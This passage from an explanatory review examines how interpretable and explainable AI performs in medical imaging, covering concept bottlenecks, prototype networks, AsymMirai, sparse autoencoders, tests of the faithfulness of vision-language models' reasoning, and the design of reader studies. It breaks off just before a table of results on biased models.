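Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the model used ten findings to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, and on photographs of 200 bird species, where it used 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee figures below are root mean square errors, a typical distance between the predicted and true grade. The bird figures are the share of photographs the model got wrong.

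| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, $f$ and $g$ trained separately | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |
| Bottleneck, $f$ and $g$ trained together | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Opaque network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
| Opaque network also trained to predict the findings | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% ± 0.2 |

The ± figures cover two standard deviations across repeated training runs. They show how much the results vary because of randomness in training, but not how much they would vary with different patients.

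The bottleneck model was less accurate than the opaque network on the birds but not on the knees. Radiologists work out the osteoarthritis grade from the same findings the bottleneck uses, so a model that sees only those findings loses very little. That wouldn't be true of a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, where the image may contain clues that aren't among the listed findings. The bottleneck was also trained on the radiologists' labels for the findings, which the ordinary opaque network lacked. When Koh and colleagues gave an opaque network the same labels, its disadvantage on the knees shrank from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the noise.

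They also worked out mathematically when a bottleneck should help. Suppose the diagnosis depends on $k$ findings, the findings depend on $d$ inputs, and all the relationships are simple weighted sums with some noise. With enough training data,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}}\le 1-s\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)$$

Excess error is the part of a model's error that comes from limited training data, and $s$ is the diagnosis's share of the total noise in the diagnosis and the findings. With 10 findings, 1,000 inputs, and noise of 1 in the diagnosis and 0.1 in the findings, $s$ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the ratio is at most a tenth. If the findings are as noisy as the diagnosis, the ratio can be as high as about a half. This is consistent with the knee results, where one version of the bottleneck needed about a quarter of the data to match the opaque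 network. But the calculation assumes that the listed findings contain everything relevant in the image, which a sceptic would dispute.

When the researchers replaced a bottleneck model's scores for two findings with the labels on file, its error on the knee task fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor took part, so this result shows what perfect corrections could achieve.

### Prototype networks

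A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of stored examples. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for breast masses on mammograms. Radiologists judge a mass partly by its margin, which may be circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). The model works as follows:

1. Layers of filters turn the image into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with a list of 512 numbers at each position.
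2. The model holds 11 prototypes. Each is a list of 512 numbers from one position in a training image, so the software can display that piece of the image.
3. It calculates the squared distance $d$ between each prototype and each position, and converts it to a similarity, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4, and a distance of 4 gives about 0.2.
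4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
5. Weighted sums of these averages give a score for each type of margin.
6. A weighted sum of the three margin scores gives the probability of cancer.

The last step is short enough to print. The total is

$$T=-16\,(\text{circumscribed})-10\,(\text{indistinct})+6\,(\text{spiculated})$$

and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-(T-155)/100})$. For example, scores of −8, −6 and 12 give a total of 260 and a probability of 0.74. A radiologist could learn something from this formula, and also object to it. Blurred margins usually count as suspicious, but here they lower the probability of cancer. There may be a good reason, since the three scores are related and one weight can compensate for another. Nobody could even raise the question by looking at the weights of an opaque network.

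Barnett and colleagues compared the model with an opaque network, giving 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Prototype network, AUC | Opaque network, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Type of margin (78 images) | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) |
| Cancer or not (75 images) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) |

The researchers conclude that interpretable models can predict margins as well as opaque ones. For cancer, the prototype network scored 0.03 lower, but with 75 images the true difference could easily be zero or several times larger. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same images had an AUC of 0.91. The comparison may slightly overstate the opaque network's performance, because the researchers chose the version that did best on the test images. It also leaves out more than half of the 1,136 masses in the collection, mostly ones with obscured margins, which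 give little indication of whether a mass is cancer.

The researchers had first tried a standard prototype network, which predicted well by matching irrelevant parts of the image. An interpretable design therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts. But the team could see the matches, so they penalised those outside areas that a radiologist had marked. This gives some support to Rudin's claim that an interpretable model would have exposed the X-ray machine shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

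### Mirai and AsymMirai

The largest comparison concerns Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within one to five years. It processes the four standard mammogram images with a set of filters called an encoder, then passes the results to a transformer, a complex network that can combine them in almost any way.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) suspected that Mirai relies on differences between the breasts. They tested this by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even for women with suspicious lesions. So they built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's encoder but replaces its transformer with a simple comparison. AsymMirai calculates how much the encoder's output differs between matching places in the left and right breasts, finds the small window with the largest difference in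 each of the two views, and averages the two differences.

They compared the models on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients at Emory University, with fewer patients in the later years.

| Risk within | AsymMirai, AUC (95% interval) | Mirai, AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
| 3 years | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) |
| 5 years | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |

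The model built to be understood performed worse here, by about 0.05. Both models scored the same women, so the right comparison is a paired test, which the paper reports. If the models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 500 times for the one-year figures and less than once in 1,000 for the others. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the intervals overlap, but that overlap doesn't account for the pairing.

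The simpler model's loss of accuracy also varied between groups. At five years, it was 0.07 for African American patients (0.61 against Mirai's 0.68), 0.04 for white patients and 0.01 for women under 50. Both models did worse for African American patients. The researchers attribute this to the shared encoder, because Mirai's training data included few African American women. That doesn't explain why the simpler model lost more accuracy in this group, which might be due to chance.

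In return, AsymMirai shows where the decisive difference is. In one woman's images, the window showed that poor positioning had produced the high score. The researchers also report an AUC of 0.92 for three-year risk among 183 patients whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. This is promising, but they picked the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after looking at the results, and at five years the group included only five women with cancer.

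Other choices can affect a model's measured performance as much as interpretability does. An earlier study had reported a five-year AUC of 0.76 for Mirai at Emory. Donnelly and colleagues got 0.71 after excluding examinations done to investigate a suspected problem. That drop of 0.05 is as large as the one from making the model interpretable in AsymMirai. Moving to a new population may lower performance more. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's C-index, which extends AUC to events that happen at different times, was 0.76–0.81 in the US, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports 0.63 in Mexican women.

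Foundation models may change the comparison. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, trained one on 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients and put its encoder into both Mirai and AsymMirai. A better encoder could raise the accuracy of both without closing the gap between them. It could also supply features so informative that AsymMirai's simple comparison is enough. The gap of 0.05 was measured with Mirai's older encoder and may not hold for this one. Ghosh and colleagues also use the model to highlight sentences in the radiologist's report that match the area behind a risk score. A doctor can learn from such a sentence what is in that area, but not how it raised the score.

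### How readable these models are

In *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Donnelly says that the reasoning behind AsymMirai's predictions is easy to understand. That is true of the last step, which looks for the biggest difference between the breasts, but an opaque encoder determines what counts as a difference.

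Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, examined this encoder by cutting mammograms into patches, grouping patches that the encoder represented similarly, and checking which groups were associated with future cancer. Some contained dense tissue or tiny calcium deposits, as a radiologist would expect. Others contained skin markers or the metal clips that doctors leave behind after a biopsy. A woman who has needed a biopsy may really be at higher risk, so a clip isn't purely a shortcut. The study doesn't show how much Mirai's score depends on clips. But a clip in one breast makes the two breasts differ, and a doctor who sees AsymMirai's window around a clip can at least ask whether the clip caused the score.

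Concept bottlenecks have a problem called leakage, in which the score for a finding carries information about something else. Suppose a bottleneck for pneumothorax doesn't list chest drains, but gives "lung edge visible" a score of 0.91 when the patient has a drain and 0.89 when the patient doesn't. A doctor would read both as "yes". But if $f$ and $g$ train together, $f$ can learn that 0.91 means a drain and raise the probability of pneumothorax, so the model still uses the drain as a shortcut.

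One of Koh and colleagues' knee models shows a sign of this. It was trained with much more weight on getting the grade right than on getting the findings right. Its error rose slightly when they replaced its scores with the correct values, which shouldn't happen if each score represents the finding it is named for. Training $f$ separately on the radiologists' labels prevents it from learning such signals, but this version had higher errors on both tasks, by 4.1 percentage points on the birds. Some of the better version's accuracy may therefore come from leakage, though it could also come from legitimate information, such as the model's confidence in each finding.

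Even without leakage, $g$ can detect a finding for the wrong reason. If bone spurs are more common in images from one hospital, $g$ could score "bone spur" partly by recognising the hospital. A developer would still need to audit $g$, though auditing ten named findings is easier than auditing a grade with no intermediate steps.

Prototype networks have a similar weakness. The software shows two image patches side by side, and a radiologist who sees spikes in both will assume that the spikes are why they match. The model compared two lists of 512 numbers, which might be close because the patches are equally bright or grainy. Two patches could also match closely while looking quite different to a person. Barnett and colleagues reply that their explanation is the calculation itself, and that experts can delete prototypes that make no medical sense. This is a fair defence of the steps after the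 comparison, but it doesn't show that the model matched the patches for the reason the radiologist assumes. One test would be to brighten a patch without changing the shapes in it and check whether the similarity score changes. The researchers suggested studies with radiologists as future work.

Labelling also takes a lot of time. Labelling ten findings for each of 36,369 knees requires about 364,000 judgements, which would take 505 hours at five seconds each. Koh and colleagues reply that doctors who are already looking at an image can add labels with little extra work, and that a bottleneck model may need fewer images. Barnett and colleagues reduced the work by having a radiologist mark the relevant areas in detail on only 30 images, though a radiologist still had to classify the margin of every mass.

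Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers interpretable design more promising than post-hoc explanation or reliance on tested reliability. Grote thinks opacity matters because it can stop a model from working in new places and stop doctors from using it well. The evidence on whether interpretable models work better in new places is mixed. When Koh and colleagues put each bird species on a different kind of background after training, the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50% of photographs and the opaque network misclassified 63%. AsymMirai, however, inherited Mirai's weakness with African American patients. Testing whether doctors make better decisions with these models requires experiments with doctors.

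### When the trade-off holds and what it costs

In these comparisons, the trade-off disappeared when people had defined the answer by features they could name, as with knee grades and the margins of masses. It remained for five-year cancer risk, where the answer is a later event and the image may contain clues that nobody has named. The result for cancer in breast masses also suggests a trade-off, but it is too imprecise to be more than weak evidence.

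Some of an opaque model's advantage may also be useless to a doctor. Barnett and colleagues suggest that their opaque network could have estimated a woman's age from her breast tissue. Age predicts cancer, but her doctor already knows her age and could count it twice.

The number of patients affected by a loss of AUC depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the average for sick patients is $\delta$ standard deviations higher. Then the AUC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. If the hospital sets the threshold so that 10% of healthy patients get a false alarm, the software detects a share $\Phi(\delta-1.28)$ of the sick patients.

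| AUC | Found per 1,000 sick patients | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 702 | 298 |
| 0.88 | 648 | 352 |
| 0.85 | 573 | 427 |

A loss of 0.02 therefore means 54 more missed cases per 1,000, and a loss of 0.05 means 129 more. An interpretable model could make up for this only if doctors caught enough of its mistakes.

Under the same assumptions, Mirai, with a five-year AUC of 0.71, flags 31% of the women who will develop cancer, and AsymMirai, with an AUC of 0.66, flags 24%. If 260 of 10,000 women will develop cancer, which is close to the rate at Emory, Mirai flags about 80 of them and AsymMirai about 63. With AsymMirai, the other 17 women still go to routine screening, which may find their cancers, but they lose the chance of earlier or more sensitive tests.

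A model with a lower AUC can also find more sick patients. If a model with an AUC of 0.88 gives sick patients scores that are 1.43 times as spread out as those of healthy ones, it finds 704 of 1,000 sick patients, slightly more than the 0.90 model in the table finds at the same false-alarm rate. Regulators should therefore compare how many cases each model finds at the threshold that hospitals will use. Rudin proposes requiring companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. If companies reported this at the hospitals' threshold, regulators could see how many more cases, if any, the opaque model finds.

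## Studies of a network's internal features and written reasons

AsymMirai's last step is easy to understand, but it compares lists of numbers from an encoder that nobody can interpret. Some researchers study the internal features of such networks to find the steps that lead from the image to the output. Others ask a model for written reasons, which the newest models readily produce.

### What a mechanistic account would contain

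A mechanistic account of the man's pneumothorax score would list the internal features that produce it, describe what in an X-ray activates each one, and give the arithmetic that combines them. A feature here is a quantity inside the network that tracks one recognisable thing, such as a chest drain.

A researcher can test the predictions of such an account by changing a feature inside the network, which is called an intervention. Suppose that, according to the account, a drain feature adds 2.52 to the network's total, $z$, which was 1.90 for this man. If the researcher sets the feature to zero partway through the calculation and lets the network finish, $z$ should drop to −0.62 and the score from 0.87 to 0.35. Halving the feature should give a score of 0.65. Neither change should affect the score for an X-ray without a drain. If the predictions held across thousands of X-rays, the account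 would be faithful, whether or not a radiologist found it plausible.

Finding the features is the hard part because they may not match the individual numbers that each layer produces. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) explain in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* that one such number may respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers, called a direction. These directions overlap, but this does little harm because any one image contains only a few of the concepts.

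### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues at Google published an early way to find such a direction. This was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method that later helped some people in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment to reject a faulty classifier. The researcher picks a concept, then collects images that show it and some random images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, $a$, at a chosen layer, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two sets of lists apart. The direction that leads from the random images towards the concept is the concept activation vector, $v$. For each image of class $k$, the software then calculates

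$$S=v\cdot\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}$$

which is how fast the total for that class rises as the list moves towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the images for which $S$ is positive. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random images and discarded any concept that scored no differently from a random direction.

The test was applied to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use to recognise that grade scored high. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also scored high, which is a likely reason the network often graded these patients too high.

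TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has thought of, so it would not have found the unknown feature that reveals patients' race. Its score measures how often a concept raises the total, but not by how much. A vector trained on images of drains may also partly represent something else those images share, such as patients lying in bed.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of concepts. It is a small second network that takes the numbers $x$ an imaging network has produced, rewrites them as a much longer list $h$, and tries to reconstruct the original from that list:

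$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d h+b_d$$

Each entry of $h$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features are zero for any one image. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training must also control the size of the columns of $W_d$. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking $h$ and enlarging $W_d$ to match, without making $h$ any sparser.

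Suppose an encoder described each X-ray with only two numbers, and represented a drain by the direction (1, 0), fluid around the lung by (0, 1) and a pacemaker by (0.8, 0.6). An X-ray that showed only a pacemaker, at strength 5, would be encoded as (4, 3). Anyone who read the two numbers separately would mistake it for a drain and some fluid. The autoencoder can reconstruct (4, 3) perfectly either as drain 4 plus fluid 3, with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as pacemaker 5, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training favours the pacemaker, which is correct here. But an X-ray that showed a drain at strength 4 and fluid at strength 3 would also be encoded as (4, 3), and the autoencoder would wrongly identify a pacemaker. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, so this ambiguity should be rarer, but the penalty still favours the explanation with the lowest total strength, whether or not it is true.

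The features have no labels at first. To label one, researchers look for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. When there are thousands of features, they usually use a language model to do this.

### Features in models of X-rays, CT scans and tissue

Abdulaal and colleagues trained a version of this autoencoder on an encoder that turns a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 49,152 features, with an average of 13.6 active per image, and its reconstructions captured 84.3% of the variation in the numbers. To label a feature, they gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports on the ten X-rays that activated it most and had the model describe what the reports had in common. The labels included pacemakers, bowel obstruction, piercings and X-rays with inverted colours. The inverted-colour feature could have alerted Zech and colleagues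 to the inverted images from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

The system then writes a report on a new X-ray by having the language model combine the labels of the active features. It therefore works like a concept bottleneck whose concepts nobody chose in advance. On a 100-point measure of how well reports identify 14 common findings, the system scored 34.3. CheXagent, a much larger model, scored 22.5, and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 scored 41.6.

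Abdulaal and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call the system "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. A label taken from reports describes what the patients had in common, which may not be what activated the feature. If most patients with bowel obstruction were lying down, the "bowel obstruction" feature could be detecting posture. The researchers tested only two features by intervention, those for pacemakers and enlarged hearts. They switched each one on and off, then used a generative model to turn the altered numbers back into an X-ray. The pacemaker appeared and disappeared as predicted, but they showed example pictures and gave no success rate. The generative model could also have added things that usually accompany a finding, as RoentMod did.

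In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two encoders. They report that ten features recover 87.8% of the performance of BiomedParse, a medical encoder, at classifying anatomy. That percentage overstates how much performance the features kept, because it is a share of the AUC, and guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80, so the ten features kept about 73% of the encoder's advantage over guessing.

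The study also included a useful control, an encoder with random weights. Autoencoders captured up to 91.5% of the variation in its numbers, close to the best result for BiomedParse (94.1%), but the features gave an AUC of at most 0.651. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features mean anything. The same caution applies to the 84.3% in the X-ray study and to *PSF-Med* (2026), where an autoencoder captured all but 0.54% of the variation in one layer of MedGemma, Google's medical model.

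To name features, Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma describe the 100 most coherent from each encoder. A second copy of MedGemma picked the right description out of five for 70 features from BiomedParse and 83 from DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The four wrong descriptions belonged to randomly chosen features, so the second copy may often have needed only to tell a brain MRI from an abdominal CT. The scans showed normal anatomy, so the study provides little evidence about features for disease, and it included no interventions.

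Researchers are also applying the method to pathology. *SCALE* (2026) describes each tile of a tissue slide with 12,288 candidate features instead of an encoder's 1,536 numbers. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) uses named features to grade prostate cancer, and *EXPOSE* (2026) aims for features that are robust to changes in image source. That would be valuable if it works, because pathology models strongly encode the hospital a slide came from.

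### Steering a report-writing model

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, tested interventions on a much larger scale. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2. GPT-4o labelled nearly all of the features, and the researchers scored each label from 0 to 1 by how well a language model could use it to predict when the feature would be active in new samples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. One of the best labels, which scored 0.96, was for descriptions of chest tubes being inserted or removed.

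The researchers then took well-labelled features and added each one's direction to the model's internal numbers while the model wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. Another language model judged whether the reports changed as the label predicted. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way with no other changes. Across all the features, the report stayed the same in about 35% of cases. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and some were serious. When the researchers boosted a feature labelled as immediate notification of findings by telephone, one report changed from stating "No pneumothorax" to describing a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung.

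Some of these failures may be due to the test. Boosting the fluid feature can't add fluid around the lung to a report that already mentions it. GPT-4o was given only text, so it was poorly suited to labeling features that respond to the image. Adding the same amount at every word is also a crude way to intervene, and a feature that steers badly could still contribute to the model's normal processing. Bouzid and colleagues also suspect that some features combine several concepts. Still, knowing a feature's label was not enough to predict the effect of changing it, which a mechanistic account has to do.

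### Why a fluent reason may not describe the computation

A model that reads X-rays and writes text might report "a thin white line near the top of the left lung, consistent with pneumothorax". It writes this a word or so at a time, choosing something likely to come next given the image and the text so far. It learned what is likely from radiologists' reports, which often cite that line. Ordinary training doesn't check whether the sentence matches the internal steps that led to the diagnosis. If the model had based its diagnosis on a chest drain in the image, it could still be most likely to write about the white line.

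A model's written reasons can affect its answer because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A reason is faithful only if what it describes in the image led the model to write it and the reason then influenced the answer. Researchers can test the first condition by changing the image and the second by changing the reason.

Some systems have a language model describe another network's heat map. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026) presents one for brain tumours. A classifier names the tumour type, and software outlines the hottest part of the heat map and uses a brain atlas to name the regions it covers. A language model then writes a report from the tumour type and the region names. It receives no other information about how the classifier reached its answer, so the report can't explain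 that more faithfully than the heat map does.

The best maps scored 0.384 for overlap with the tumours, where 1 is perfect. That score depended on choosing each image's cut-off by comparing the map with the true outline, which a hospital would not have. The atlas names regions of the cortex, so it does not cover the pituitary gland, but 40% of the images showed pituitary tumours. Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports on variety of vocabulary, readability and coherence, so a clear, varied report would score well even if it named the wrong lobe.

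### Changing the image

The simplest way to test whether a model uses an image is to remove it. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) gave four models 60 questions from Italian medical exams that can't be answered properly without the picture, then replaced each picture with a blank. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25% and the other three models' by less than 10%, according to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026).

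Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question the same and swapped the X-ray for one from another patient. They asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. A language model that never received an image got 55.3% right, which was better than two of the systems that received images.

Four systems clearly used the image. They changed 48.4–59.5% of the answers they had originally got right when the new X-ray had the opposite label, but only 18–26% when it had the same label. Ordinary mistakes could account for many of the answers that stayed the same when the label changed, because a system can use the new X-ray and still misclassify it. These systems averaged only 62–69% across the diseased and healthy cases.

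Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) make a claim with a similar problem in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. They studied a model whose training rewarded correct answers to questions about images. When they shuffled the images, the model changed only 39.8% of its answers, and they conclude that it ignored the image in the other 60.2%. But two patients' scans often have the same correct answer, so a model that used the image could still give the same answer after the shuffle. Comparing the model with other versions is more informative. It had changed 48.2% of its answers before this training, and a version trained on text alone changed 50.0%, so training on images seems to have made the model less sensitive to them.

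Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made a much more precise change. They used software to replace the lesion with matching tissue, then asked nine commercial models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4, whether the lesion was there. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. The models were right about 83–89% of images that contained the lesion, but they also reported a finding on 41.1–61.6% of the images from which it had been erased. None reported a finding when the image was plain grey, so the models weren't answering from the question alone.

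In interim results, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 images from which it had been erased. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7–56.1%). The models may have been responding to the surrounding tissue or an instrument in view. If a model had written "there is a polyp" about one of these 20 images and given reasons, those reasons could not have been based on a visible polyp.

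Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on such edited images, and it then reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. On unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before the training. A later version, also trained on ordinary images, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital. Developers can apparently correct this fault with more training, but a model can pass the erasure test without improving on unedited images.

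### Misleading hints and edited reasons

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave six models chest X-rays with hints, such as a made-up radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer. They then checked whether the models' written reasons mentioned the hint. Hints in the text changed the explanations more than changes to the image did. More accurate answers did not reliably come with more faithful reasons. Moll and colleagues add that an explanation can mention a hint's influence without its reasoning being based on the evidence.

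*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's written reasons affect its answers. The researchers changed one clinical detail in what LLaVA-Med or a small version of MedGemma had written, for example from "enlarged" to "normal", and checked whether the answer changed to match. In one version of the test, they put the edited text where the model's own reasoning would be, and the model only had to finish with an answer. In the other, they presented the text as outside evidence.

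| Test | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer followed the edit, shown as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer followed the edit, shown as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer followed an edit of left or right, shown as own reasoning | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer changed after harmless rewording of own reasoning | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Most answers followed the edited reasoning, which is evidence that written reasons affect the answer. Bhowal and colleagues go further and suggest that someone who reads such reasons "is reading the thing that produced the answer". But the reasons were very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is "the heart appears enlarged", the reasoning already contains the answer, so an answer that follows it proves little. Edits to the words "left" and "right"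 were a harder test. LLaVA-Med followed them less often than any other kind of edit, and MedGemma followed fewer than half, though there were only 29 and 38 examples respectively. A doctor who read "left" in the reasoning could not count on the answer being about the left side.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the written reasons depend on the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med answers yes whatever X-ray it receives. Its answers can still follow its written reasons closely, but this doesn't make the reasons a more accurate description of the X-ray.

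### How far this is from a regulatory claim

Suppose a manufacturer told a regulator that its pneumothorax classifier does not depend on chest drains, because engineers had switched off the drain feature and the scores hardly moved. The classifier could still depend on drains if the network held the same information in three features, each adding 0.84 to $z$. Switching off one of them would lower the man's score only from 0.87 to 0.74, while switching off all three would lower it to 0.35. Bouzid and colleagues found several pairs of features with nearly identical labels, so this is a realistic worry. The drain could also act through the part of the network's numbers that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A regulator also could not expect two audits to produce the same list of features, because Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn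 different ones.

Some researchers expect these problems to shrink quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Such optimism has proved right before. Abdulaal and colleagues recount that researchers doubted sparse autoencoders would work beyond small models until a team found large numbers of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They estimate that training their own X-ray autoencoder cost $3.25, so an auditor could afford to train hundreds. Much of the difficulty with MAIRA-2 was in labelling its features, and the model that labelled them dates from November 2024 and was given no X-rays. Current models could probably label features far better and run many more interventions.

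Better labels alone would not be enough, however. None of these medical studies predicted how far a diagnosis would shift when a feature changed and then measured the actual shift across many patients. That experiment is feasible now, and accurate predictions would be much stronger evidence than any reconstruction percentage. Newer models have not reliably improved written reasons so far. In Gurram and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Sol still reported 51.6% of the lesions that had been erased, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, reported 58.9%.

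A manufacturer can test whether a network relies on a chest drain by painting the drain out of the image, without studying the network's internal features. Internal features would be most useful for things that cannot be painted out, such as whatever reveals a patient's race. If researchers could find that information inside a diagnostic network and switch it off, they could measure whether the diagnoses depend on it.

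## Experiments on whether explanations help doctors

Even a faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads someone to a better decision. Researchers test whether it does in reader studies, where doctors diagnose cases whose correct answers the researchers already know.

### How a reader study works

In the most informative design, doctors read the same cases without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the AI's answer plus an explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. Researchers who skipped the second condition would attribute any effect of the answer alone to the explanation.

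If every doctor goes through all three conditions, differences in skill cancel out, but the doctors may improve with practice or remember an image. Randomly assigning each doctor to one condition avoids these problems, though it takes many more doctors to detect the same effect.

An experiment must also include some wrong AI advice to measure how often an explanation leads people to accept a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, so it couldn't measure this.

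Researchers can measure doctors' accuracy, their speed, how much they say they trust the AI, and the share of its errors they catch. A good result on one measure is little evidence of a good result on the others. For *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), two radiologists read ten CT scans, then reviewed a model's written reasoning and filled in a questionnaire about it. Their ratings could show that they found the reasoning useful, but not that it would help them notice an error.

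### How accuracy can rise while doctors catch fewer errors

Suppose doctors are answering a yes-or-no question, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer from the AI gives the right one. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 50%. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and doctors accept a share $c$ of its correct answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, then

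$$\text{accuracy}=ac+(1-a)(1-w)$$

For an AI that is right in 80% of cases, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78 without explanations and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 with them.

| | AI right in 80% of cases | AI right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy without explanations | 78% | 76% |
| Doctors' accuracy with explanations | 82% | 74% |
| AI errors caught without explanations | 70% | 70% |
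| AI errors caught with explanations | 50% | 50% |

Among 1,000 patients, the better AI makes 200 errors. Doctors catch 140 of these errors without explanations and 100 with explanations. But with explanations they also reject 80 fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy improves. These explanations raise accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Yet they make doctors slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 50 percentage points to 40.

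An average can also hide harm to one group. In the earlier example, a pneumothorax classifier is right for 95% of patients without a chest drain and 60% of patients with one. The same explanations would raise doctors' accuracy from 79.5% to 88% for patients without drains, but lower it from 76% to 74% for patients with them. If one patient in ten has a drain, overall accuracy would rise from 79% to 87%, and reporting only that increase would make the explanations look successful.

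### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to the medical newspaper The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, they decided whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They judged the first two cases without AI and the next six with it. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray the model was using.

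Some of the models were deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these models' explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

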